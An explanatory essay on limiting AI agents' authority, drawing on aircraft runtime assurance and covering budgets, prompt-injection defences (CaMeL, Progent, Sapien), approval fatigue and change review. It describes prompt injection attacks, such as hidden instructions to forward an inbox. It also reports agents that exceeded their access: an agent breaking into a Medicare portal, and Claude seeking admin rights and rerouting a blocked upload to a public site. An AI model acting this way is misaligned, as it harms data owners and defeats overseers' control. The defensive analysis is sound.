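ASTM's input manager is meant to prevent this. It rejects values outside a plausible range and uses known relationships between independent measurements to check them against each other. After Qantas Flight 72, the ATSB suggested a check of this kind, comparing angle of attack with pitch. Auto GCAS has its own integrity tests, because a failed navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

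When those tests find a fault, Auto GCAS stays off and the pilot keeps flying. But if the monitor is supervising a learned controller, switching off the monitor leaves unverified software controlling the aircraft, so the aircraft needs a backup that works without the missing data.

A small error can matter a lot even when the equations are right. If the car's sensor overstates the distance to the wall by 20 metres, the filter will try to stop the car up to 20 metres beyond the wall. The car could hit it at up to

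√(2 × 5 × 20) ≈ 14 metres per second,

or about 50 km/h, with the filter working exactly as designed.

The equations may be wrong too. On a wet road that halves the car's braking, stopping from 20 metres per second takes 80 metres. A filter set for a dry road would let the car hold its speed at that distance, when it would have to start braking to stop in time. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extended the theory to machines whose motion departs from the model, but someone still has to estimate how slippery the road might be. A filter always set for a wet road would make the car brake at 100 metres on a dry one, where the original filter would let it accelerate, and drivers would soon complain or turn it off.

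Simulating the backup manoeuvre on board helps when conditions change, because engineers can update the simulation more easily than they can recalculate a whole region. But errors grow as the prediction gets longer, so a one-minute manoeuvre is harder to check than a two-second one.

Runtime assurance also requires the backup to bring the system to a safe state. A car or a hovering drone can often stop, though stopping in the fast lane of a motorway may be worse than carrying on. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its backup might make it circle over clear ground, and a spacecraft's backup might put it into a safe orbit. If the backup suddenly moves a robot that is fastened to another machine, it could damage both.

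Two dangers may also call for different responses. A drone about to hit a hill and cross into forbidden airspace may have no manoeuvre in its list that avoids both. One design that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so the drone may enter the forbidden airspace. A single system that combines all the monitors can find a better response, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

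### What aviation regulators accept so far

Neither the FAA nor EASA has a general, settled way to certify a learned controller for a flight-critical job. In its roadmap, the FAA accepts that AI "may have a degree of control authority over specific flight functions", while the designer stays accountable for it. The agency expects its existing rules on aircraft systems to be adequate for software that stops learning before it enters service. It considers its detailed software guidance inadequate because that guidance relies on tracing each piece of code to a requirement.

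The agency wants companies to start with small drones and with functions whose failure would do little harm. In 2024 it thought it might be able to agree with other regulators on methods for high-risk learned systems in three to five years. It expected software that keeps learning in flight to take longer, because each aircraft could end up with a different, untested version.

The FAA wants research on runtime assurance to establish whether designers have built the monitor's model correctly and how confident anyone can be in the backup. It also asks why a backup that guarantees safe performance is not the main system. Auto GCAS's backup could not be the main system because it only rolls the aircraft level and pulls up, which is not enough to fly a whole mission. The question is harder to answer for a drone whose backup is a conventional autopilot that could fly the entire route, because the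 learned controller must then perform enough better to justify the added risk. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report that assessed runtime assurance among other methods, concluded that aviation still needs new standards and certification processes for AI.

Europe has gone further towards formal rules. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels, from automated data analysis to operations with little or no human intervention. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They cover systems that assist people or work alongside them, and both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

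The proposal leaves reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a score, for later. Engineers commonly use this method to train controllers, so the proposal omits much of the software that runtime assurance is meant to keep within limits. In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance that explores reinforcement learning and the highest level of automation, and took comments until 12 August.

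The industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, which regulators hope to draw on, is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publishing their joint standard. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives 31 December 2026. It also lists a separate study, due in June 2027, of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

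## How can an AI agent's authority in software be limited?

An AI agent that works in software acts through tools, which are functions, such as sending an email or paying a refund, that other programs run when the model calls them. Each call names a tool and supplies details such as the recipient and the amount, so a separate program can check the call and block it before anything happens. That program does the same job as the monitor in runtime assurance, which checks predicted flight paths.

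Every part of control authority has a counterpart in software. The table gives examples for a hypothetical agent that issues refunds for an online shop.

| Part of control authority | Software counterpart | Example for a refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one command | Amount per action | No refund above $50 |
| Rate | Actions per minute or hour | At most 40 refunds an hour |
| Duration | Expiry of access | The agent's login expires after a day unless a manager renews it |
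| Repetition | Retries | After two failed attempts at a payment, the agent must stop and report it |
| Cumulative effect | Total budget | At most $2,000 in any 24 hours |
| Conditions for acting | Permitted contexts | Only for orders delivered in the past 30 days |
| Priority over the human | Approval and stopping | A manager approves refunds above $20 and can cancel the agent's login |

If a refund goes through but its confirmation is lost, the agent can try again and pay twice, unless each refund has a reference number that lets the payment service recognise the repeat. Cancelling the agent's login stops it even if it ignores an instruction to stop. But like using the cutout switches on the MAX, this only prevents further actions and does not reverse those already taken, such as refunds already paid.

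### Why the rules belong outside the model

Security engineers try to give each program only the access its task needs, a principle called least privilege. An agent that summarises an inbox needs to read email but not send it. If it has permission to send email, a mistake or an attack can cause it to do so.

The easiest way to restrict an agent is to write a limit into its instructions, such as "never refund more than $50", and the model will usually comply. But a model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, hiding instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent will read. A customer might write in a refund request that the shop has raised the limit to $5,000. Willison (2025) wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that nobody knew a reliable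 way to make a model follow the instructions in one part of a text while treating the rest only as data.

Some newer models resist these attacks far better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each. An average of 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no extra safeguards, compared with 19 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. Anthropic commissioned the comparison. The testers had tuned their attacks against an older Claude model, so attacks adapted to the newer ones might succeed more often.

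The results also show how much a company's protection could change if it switched models. A check in the payment service, by contrast, refuses a $51 refund whichever model requests it. But the check limits the agent only if the agent can't change or bypass it, for example by editing the file that holds its permissions or logging in with a manager's password.

### What the refund agent can pay out in a day

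Suppose the shop sets only the first two limits in the table, $50 a refund and 40 refunds an hour. Both look cautious. An agent that malfunctions for a whole day can still pay out

50 × 40 × 24 = $48,000.

If the shop normally pays about 50 refunds a day, averaging $18 each, the agent needs about $900 a day. The two limits allow more than 50 times that. A cumulative limit of $2,000 in any 24 hours would cover a day with twice the usual refunds. The shop can also require a manager's approval for any refund above $20.

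| Limits in force | Most the agent can pay in 24 hours without approval | Time to reach that amount |
|---|---|---|
| $50 a refund, 40 an hour | $48,000 | 24 hours |
| The same, with approval above $20 | $19,200 | 24 hours |
| The same as the first row, with a $2,000 cumulative limit | $2,000 | 1 hour |
| All four | $2,000 | 2.5 hours |

The cumulative limit sets the most the shop can lose. Adding the approval threshold doesn't lower that amount, but the agent takes longer to reach it, so someone has more time to notice. The threshold has to apply to the total refunded on an order, or the agent could split a $50 refund into three smaller ones that no manager would see.

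The shop also has to decide when the budget refills, much as Boeing had to decide when MCAS could take a new reference position. If it refills at midnight, the agent can pay $2,000 in the hour before and another $2,000 in the hour after. Limiting the total over any 24-hour period prevents this, although a fault that nobody notices for 30 days could still cost $60,000. And if the shop runs ten copies of the agent, each with its own budget, together they can pay $20,000 a day. The shop should therefore set the budget on the account that pays the refunds, so that all the copies draw on the same money.

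A tight budget will sometimes block legitimate work. If the shop recalls a faulty kettle, the agent may reach its $2,000 limit by mid-morning, and customers will have to wait until a manager raises it. Delayed refunds are a nuisance, but an agent that orders medicine for a hospital would need a more generous budget, or a person who can raise it at any hour.

The payment service can't determine from these figures whether a particular customer is owed money. To limit payments to customers who are owed money, the permissions have to depend on the task and on what the agent has found out while doing it.

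### CaMeL: keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, uses two language models. One plans the work and never sees untrusted text. The other reads untrusted text and has no tools. Willison, whose own earlier proposal CaMeL builds on, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

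1. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: get the email, find the address, send the reminder.
2. A separate interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. The reading model extracts an address from the email and returns nothing else.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from an untrusted email. Before sending the reminder, it checks whether the user's rules allow mail to that address, and asks the user if they don't.

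An attacker who plants instructions in the email can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads them. The attacker can still make the reading model return a different address. Willison's earlier design also used two models but didn't record where each piece of data came from, so it would have sent the reminder to the attacker. CaMeL's fourth step is meant to catch the changed address.

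Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of these attacks and that agents complete about as many tasks with it as without it. However, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), by Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft, reports that defences of this kind reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 percent.

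They also think the usual comparison is unfair to the protected agents. Those agents have to finish without any human help, while the unprotected agents take actions that a careful company would make a person approve. The complaint is reasonable, but the design itself causes some of the loss. If a user says "do the tasks on this list", the planning model can't write a complete program without knowing what is on the list.

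### Progent: permissions that change during the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent plan as usual and checks each tool request against a set of rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on the details of the request, such as allowing chat messages only to a certain person. Progent blocks any request that no rule allows.

In one example of Progent's use, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. A language model therefore proposes new permissions to read email, look up the user's Slack name and post there. After the lookup, it narrows the posting permission to that name. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider.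 The agent tries to follow it, but Progent blocks the request because the agent has no permission to send email. The agent then posts the summary.

The language model that proposes new permissions reads the same messages, so the hidden instruction might fool it too. Progent therefore passes each proposal to a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If *A*(*P*) is the set of requests that the current rules *P* allow, then new rules *P′* take effect automatically only when

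*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that they allow nothing the old rules did not. Any other change needs approval, either from a person or from a policy that the user set beforehand.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, Progent cut the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9 percent to 1.0 percent. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, it cut the share from 70.3 percent to 3.9 percent. The agents completed about as many tasks as without it. Shi and colleagues ran these tests with a setting that approved every expansion, to imitate a careless user, so the reduction did not come from the solver. Most of the benefit on AgentDojo came from the first set of rules, which the language model wrote from the user's request alone and which cut successful attacks to 2.5 percent without any updates.

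*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent for still depending on a language model to filter out malicious instructions when it updates the rules. The solver addresses this criticism if somebody reviews the expansions or the user refuses them all, but not if the user approves them all. When people reviewed every expansion carefully, no attacks succeeded, and only 6 percent of updates needed their attention.

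Progent checks each request separately against its rules, which leaves the same gap as in MCAS, where each activation was limited but the total effect of repeated activations was not. A rule that allows one $50 refund also allows the 960th. A company using such rules for payments would have to enforce a limit on total spending somewhere else.

### Sapien: permissions that depend on earlier actions

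*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design from Google that can limit a whole sequence of actions. Its example is the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". A simple list of allowed tools would have to include the one that sends money, and a hijacked agent could then send any sum to anyone. Sapien's rules require the agent to read the list of transactions first, and then allow a payment only to someone on last week's list, for an amount on that list. Because the rules describe the permitted sequence, they can also limit the agent to one payment.

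Most tests of such defences plant malicious instructions and count how often the agent obeys them. The result depends partly on how well the model resists, so a resistant model can make weak rules look strong. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed the attacker fully controlled the agent, and checked whether the rules allowed any sequence of requests that would achieve the attacker's goal. They compared Sapien with a list of allowed tools written for each task. Toolathlon, their second benchmark, has longer tasks in realistic versions of 32 applications.

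| Benchmark | Attacks blocked by a list of allowed tools | Attacks blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 97 tasks and 949 attacks | 83 to 87 percent, depending on the model | 93 to 95 percent |
| Toolathlon, 108 tasks and 212 attacks | 32 percent | 65 percent |

Sapien leaves a higher share of attacks open on AgentDojo than Progent's 1 percent, but the two figures aren't comparable because Progent's test gave the model a chance to resist. Both defences in the table did worse on Toolathlon, where the attacks misused tools that the tasks needed.

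Sapien slightly reduced the number of tasks agents completed. On AgentDojo, agents using it finished one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than unrestricted agents, and on Toolathlon they came within 4 percent. It had a larger effect on speed. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548, mostly because a language model had to write the rules before the agent could start. Checking a request against the finished rules took less than a thousandth of a second, unless the check itself called a language model.

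On each benchmark, more than 80 percent of the successful attacks depended on meaning. In one Toolathlon test, the attacker tried to change a job candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation in a summary the agent had to write. Fixed rules can specify the file's name and folder, but they can't check whether the summary is honest. Sapien can use a second language model to compare the text with its source, but the tests were designed on the assumption that an attacker could fool that model too.

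### How well do people check an agent's actions?

When rules can't determine whether an action should be allowed, many companies rely on a person to approve it. The best measurements of this practice come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask users by default before running a command. Anthropic found that users approved 97 percent of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users weren't paying attention.

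In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and one approval request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

An automated check, itself an AI model, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0 percent. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked to only 89.6 percent.

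Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and developers protecting their own code probably check requests more carefully. But about 62 percent of real users had at some time turned approvals off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals off.

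If the shop's managers caught false refunds at the rate the testers caught dangerous commands, they would approve about 86 of every 100. Without a cumulative limit, the agent could request 960 refunds of $50 and still pay out

960 × 50 × 0.864 ≈ $41,500 a day.

Managers might do much better with refunds, which are easier to judge than shell commands. But a company that assumes they will without checking repeats Boeing's mistake of assuming that pilots would respond correctly to MCAS.

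People seem to review an agent's requests more carefully when it asks them fewer, larger questions. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3 percent of single commands. Some of those users may just prefer another approach, but they appear to read the plans.

Kolluri and colleagues apply a similar idea in an agent called Prudentia. Suppose a harmless email lists ten tasks, each of which would need approval because the list came from an untrusted source. Prudentia can ask the user to vouch for the email once and then carry out all ten. On AgentDojo, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer human decisions than FIDES, an earlier Microsoft system that, like CaMeL, tracks where data came from. The drawback is that each decision covers more, so a user who overlooks a planted task among the ten won't have another chance to refuse it.

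### Agents that exceeded their access

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events, largely from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards on its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out instructions without a password.

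The agent retrieved public and non-public data, including parts of the portal's program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI told the Australian government that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

Nobody had given the agent permission to do this, and a list of approved websites might not have prevented it. A portal of official medical statistics is an obvious place to research medical spending, so it could easily have been on the list. The agent needed permission only to request published reports from the portal, and OpenAI needed an alarm for anything unusual.

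OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. The company emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and the agency's staff noticed the email the next day. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister criticised OpenAI's response. A stop button helps only once somebody knows there is a problem, but a budget or an expiry date limits what an agent can do before then.

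*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes further cases, beyond the Medicare breach, that involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical and took months to discover or disclose them. A limit on each action would have done little to stop the OpenAI agent that, according to Scientific American, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, through many thousands of separate actions.

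Sometimes an agent goes wrong by requesting far more access than its task needs. An Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. In another session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Anthropic says its automated check stopped both, though these are the company's own examples of its product working.

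### Where the comparison with aircraft strains

MCAS could move one surface in two directions, so engineers could work out the worst it could do. An agent that can run any program it writes has no fixed list of possible actions. Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a similar problem. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, point out that the same click might log a user in or delete data, depending on what is under the pointer.

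The best approach is to replace general tools with narrow ones, because a tool that pays one refund is much easier to limit than one that runs any program. Where that isn't possible, a planner can write out the permitted steps beforehand. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL, which works this way, for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their plans needed about 40 branches on average to cover what might appear, compared with about four on AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. An attacker could still use a fake cookie notice to steer an agent onto the wrong branch of its plan.

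Harm is also harder to calculate in software. Engineers can calculate how much mistrim a pilot can hold against, but no formula gives the number of leaked emails a company can survive. For some tasks a simple measure works well enough, such as dollars for a refund agent or records changed for a database agent. For others, companies can rank harms by severity, much as aviation does. Anthropic graded real sessions on a scale where overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7 and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Companies can use such a scale to decide which actions need the strictest limits, but not to calculate how many actions scoring 3 add up to one scoring 7.

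Aviation's probability targets are based on parts failing by chance. An attacker looks for one input that works and uses it repeatedly, so Willison argues that stopping 99 percent of attacks is a failing grade in security. Aviation's single-failure rule for flight controls is better suited to this threat because it applies however unlikely the failure is. Tiffany and colleagues took the same approach by assuming that an attacker had taken over the agent. The $2,000 limit on refunds also holds however clever the attacker is, provided the payment service enforces it correctly.

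Steps that are harmless alone can do damage together. Reading a confidential file and emailing a supplier may each be fine, but doing one after the other can leak the file. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, argue that security is therefore a property of the whole sequence. Their extension to CaMeL checks a plan before any of it runs. If a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network, CaMeLoT rejects a plan that leaves out the approval and returns it to the planning model for repair.

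Labels on data can catch combinations that no plan reveals. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then text that draws on both may go only to

{Ann, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}.

The label stays with the text through every later step, so the agent can't remove it by summarising the text. But someone has to label the original documents correctly, and few companies have done that for everything an agent might read.

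The last difference is that an AI agent that meets a limit may well try another route. MCAS did not try another way to move the stabilizer when a pilot used the cutout switches. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the automated check stopped it. The agent in the Medicare case also went to the portal after failing elsewhere.

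Knowing the limits can make a cooperative agent more useful. Sapien shows the agent its rules and explains each refusal, and on Toolathlon agents got past 84 percent of refusals with one further attempt. The rules don't have to be secret, because the simulated attacker in the security tests could also read them. The danger is in routes that nobody thought to limit. Engineers can reduce it by blocking whatever they haven't expressly allowed, counting every route against the same total, and treating repeated refusals as a warning. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action. Ending the session would be safer, because people catch so few dangerous commands late in a session, but it would also interrupt more legitimate work.

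## Who reviews an AI agent's authority when it grows?

In most companies, the team that runs an AI agent decides what else it may do. Someone adds a tool or raises a limit, often within minutes, and the company doesn't have to tell any outside body unless the agent is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Boeing, by contrast, was answerable to a regulator when it raised MCAS's limit without redoing the safety analysis.

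The refund agent from the previous section could gain authority in several ways.

| What changes | Example | Does the list of permissions change? |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | The agent can also change delivery addresses | Yes |
| A higher limit | The largest refund rises from $50 to $200 | Yes |
| A new setting | The agent starts serving wholesale customers | Often not |
| A removed approval step | Managers stop approving refunds above $20 | Yes, unless they keep the step and approve everything unread |
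| A more capable model | The shop switches to a newer model | No |

Small increases can also add up. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change after release, describes how changes that each pass a check on their own can together widen an agent's authority. If the shop lets its team raise a limit by 10 percent a month without review, then after a year the limit has grown by a factor of

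1.1¹² ≈ 3.1.

The shop can prevent this by measuring every increase from the last version that someone fully reviewed. Measuring from the most recent change would repeat the mistake in how the original MCAS's reference position was set.

### When only the model changes

What an agent can do in practice is the overlap between the actions its permissions allow, *A*, and the actions its model is able to carry out, *C*:

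*A* ∩ *C*.

If *C* grows, the overlap can grow while *A* stays exactly the same.

Permissions often allow more than anyone intended, and this may go unnoticed while the model is too weak to exploit them. Suppose an agent could break into a server through a web connection it is allowed to use, but only by getting 20 steps right in a row. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time succeeds in 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, of attempts. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds in about 82 percent. The older model's errors had limited what the agent could do, although nobody had chosen or recorded that limit. The g-force condition in the first version of MCAS gave similar accidental protection against a broken vane.

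A company that reviews an agent only when someone edits its permissions will miss this, because switching models doesn't change them. The shop's tests may not help either, because they measure how well the agent handles refunds and will show a better model as an improvement. If the shop rents its model over the internet, the supplier may also update it without the shop's team doing anything.

Other changes can have the same effect. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists several, including updates to an agent's instructions, memory, learned skills and helper agents. It adds that authority can become inappropriate even if nothing about the agent changes. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) describe a coding agent that finishes testing a program and moves on to publishing it. Its model and tools are the same, but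 a mistake would now affect a live service.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 cases in which agents failed the people using them. In 44 of these cases, or 6 percent, an old permission stayed in use after the conditions behind it had changed. The collection covers only known failures, so it probably undercounts this kind, which users seldom notice.

An expiry date on an agent's permissions forces a review even when nobody has noticed a change, but few designs seem to include one. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep running and remembering, of which only 72 deal with authority. The survey found many ways to grant and check permissions, but almost none to withdraw them as circumstances change, let them lapse, or audit whether they were still valid when the agent used them.

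### A change record for one agent

Suppose the shop also has a support agent that reads a database of 80,000 customers to answer their questions. Its team now wants it to correct delivery addresses and phone numbers too. Before anyone switches this on, the team fills in a change record.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What changes? | The agent gets a tool that overwrites details in a customer's record. The model, instructions and rate limit stay the same. |
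| Which assumptions no longer hold? | That a mistake ends with one wrong answer; that the limit of 100 requests a minute only protects the server from overload; that only staff can alter data other systems use |
| Worst cumulative effect as proposed | All 80,000 records wrong in 13 hours and 20 minutes |
| New limits | Address and phone number only, and at most 200 records in any 24 hours |
| Worst cumulative effect with those limits | 600 wrong records over a three-day weekend |
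| Who must sign? | The database's owner and a security engineer, neither of whom reports to the agent's team |
| How can the shop reverse it? | Withdraw the tool, then restore the old values from a log the agent can't edit |
| When does the approval lapse? | After six months, or sooner if the model, tools or type of customer change |

The worst case comes from the old rate limit:

80,000 ÷ 100 = 800 minutes.

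An agent that started to malfunction at six in the evening would finish before the office opened. The rate limit was unchanged, but it had been chosen for an agent that could only read. If about 120 customers change their details on a normal day, a cumulative limit of 200 leaves room for a busy day.

Restricting the support agent to two fields protects the refund agent, which pays only for orders delivered in the past 30 days and gets the delivery date from this database. If the support agent could write delivery dates, an attacker could talk it into making an old order look recent, and the refund agent would then pay while following its own rules. Nobody would have changed the refund agent, so its team would have no reason to review it. The change record therefore needs to list every system that reads the affected fields. One of those systems prints address labels, so the shop should also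 send a message to the customer's old phone number before posting anything to a new address.

The people who sign off on an agent's new authority must be able to refuse it, and they need the worst-case figures as well as the description. A proposal to let an agent correct addresses sounds harmless, even when the same authority would let it corrupt every record overnight.

Reversing the change takes some preparation. Restoring the previous night's backup would also wipe out genuine changes that staff had made since, so the log has to hold the old value, the new value and the time of each edit. Even a perfect log can't recall parcels. At 100 requests a minute, the agent could use up each day's allowance in two minutes. If customers order once every 30 days on average, the number of parcels sent to wrong addresses over the three days would be

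200 × (3 + 2 + 1) ÷ 30 = 40.

### Which rules would trigger a review?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system for reviewing changes to products that contain AI. Makers of medical devices generally need a new submission for each significant change to a device, according to *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*, by the consultancy McDermott+. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets them get a set of changes approved in advance. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without another submission.

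For example, a company whose program reads X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new hospitals, as long as its accuracy on a fixed set of tests stays above a stated figure. Letting the program order treatment would be a new use, which no retraining plan would cover.

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must assess it again after a "substantial modification". That means a change that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes the provider specified beforehand don't count as substantial modifications, as with the FDA's plans. But for most high-risk uses the provider does the assessment itself, so the new assessment need not involve anyone from outside. The shop's support agent would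 probably not be high-risk.

Under their own safety frameworks, AI companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, test their models against them, and promise stronger safeguards once a model crosses one. This is the only one of these mechanisms built around the growth in capability that a list of permissions doesn't show. However, the company itself judges whether its model has crossed a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked one such judgement in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review was published on 5 November, 113 days later, by which time an agent updated every week would have changed 16 times.

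The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how to identify agents and authorise their actions. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

| Mechanism | What triggers a review | Who reviews | What the reviewer can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
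| FDA change plans | A significant change outside the approved plan | The FDA | Sale of the modified device |
| EU AI Act | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | Usually the provider | Sale of the modified system, until it passes |
| Companies' safety frameworks | A model reaching a capability threshold | The company | Its own release or internal use |
| NIST's work on agents | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing |

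None of them would have made the shop fill in its change record.

### Is review too slow for weekly updates?

Developers have a reasonable objection to reviewing every change in full. If a full review takes one person three weeks and a company updates its agent weekly, the reviews take

52 × 3 = 156 weeks

of work a year, or three people's full-time work on one agent. Every update would also arrive three weeks late, including those that fix security holes. Approving a range of changes in advance reduces the load. If only four of the 52 updates fall outside the range, the full reviews take 12 weeks.

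Zhang and Zhang propose a version of this for agents. When a user grants authority, the grant fixes a ceiling *B*, the set of effects the agent may ever have under it. It also lists the kinds of change the agent may go through without losing the grant. An external monitor that the agent can't alter enforces both. If *P* is the set of permissions someone proposes to make active, the monitor activates only

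*P* ∩ *B*.

Anyone can narrow the active permissions at any time. Widening them requires evidence, such as a low error rate, and only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling on them.

In the shop's case, the ceiling would be 200 corrections a day to two fields. The agent might start with 50 a day and move up to 200 after a month of accurate work. The grant could remain in force if the shop reworded an instruction, or if an update to the same model passed the shop's tests. Switching to another company's model would suspend the grant, even if every permission stayed the same and every action stayed below the ceiling, because a list of permissions can't show that the model has changed.

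The evidence for widening an agent's authority is harder to get right. An agent's record of completed tasks often comes from its own session, so a manipulated agent could help justify its own promotion. Zhang and Zhang accept that the ceiling is then the only security guarantee. A stronger guarantee needs something the agent can't produce, such as a check by an independent evaluator or a fresh signature. Their proof that changes to the agent can't push it past the ceiling assumes that every relevant action passes through the monitor and that no action has effects the monitor doesn't account for. The agent's requests in the Medicare breach would have broken the second assumption.

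Someone also has to decide whether a change falls inside the range. If the team that made the change decides, it can get this wrong, as Boeing did with MCAS.

Pre-approved ranges still seem better for most updates, provided they cover what the agent can do as well as which lines of code may change. Firm limits make this approach much easier. As long as the database itself rejects the 201st correction, a more capable model can't increase the maximum damage possible in a day through that tool. The reviewer of a model upgrade can then concentrate on whether the new model could get around the database's check, instead of having to predict everything it might do.

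### What outside evaluators can see and stop

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company uses an unreleased model internally. It adds that many risks depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company monitors every use of it. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that final testing couldn't have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because it happened much earlier in development.

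METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot review of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ran inside their own companies. In October, Anthropic went further and let six METR employees work in its offices. They have access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides which information falls into those categories.

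In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and describe how they affected its findings, so readers know that evidence is missing, though they can't check it.

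In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. One of the pilot's questions is whether models try to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

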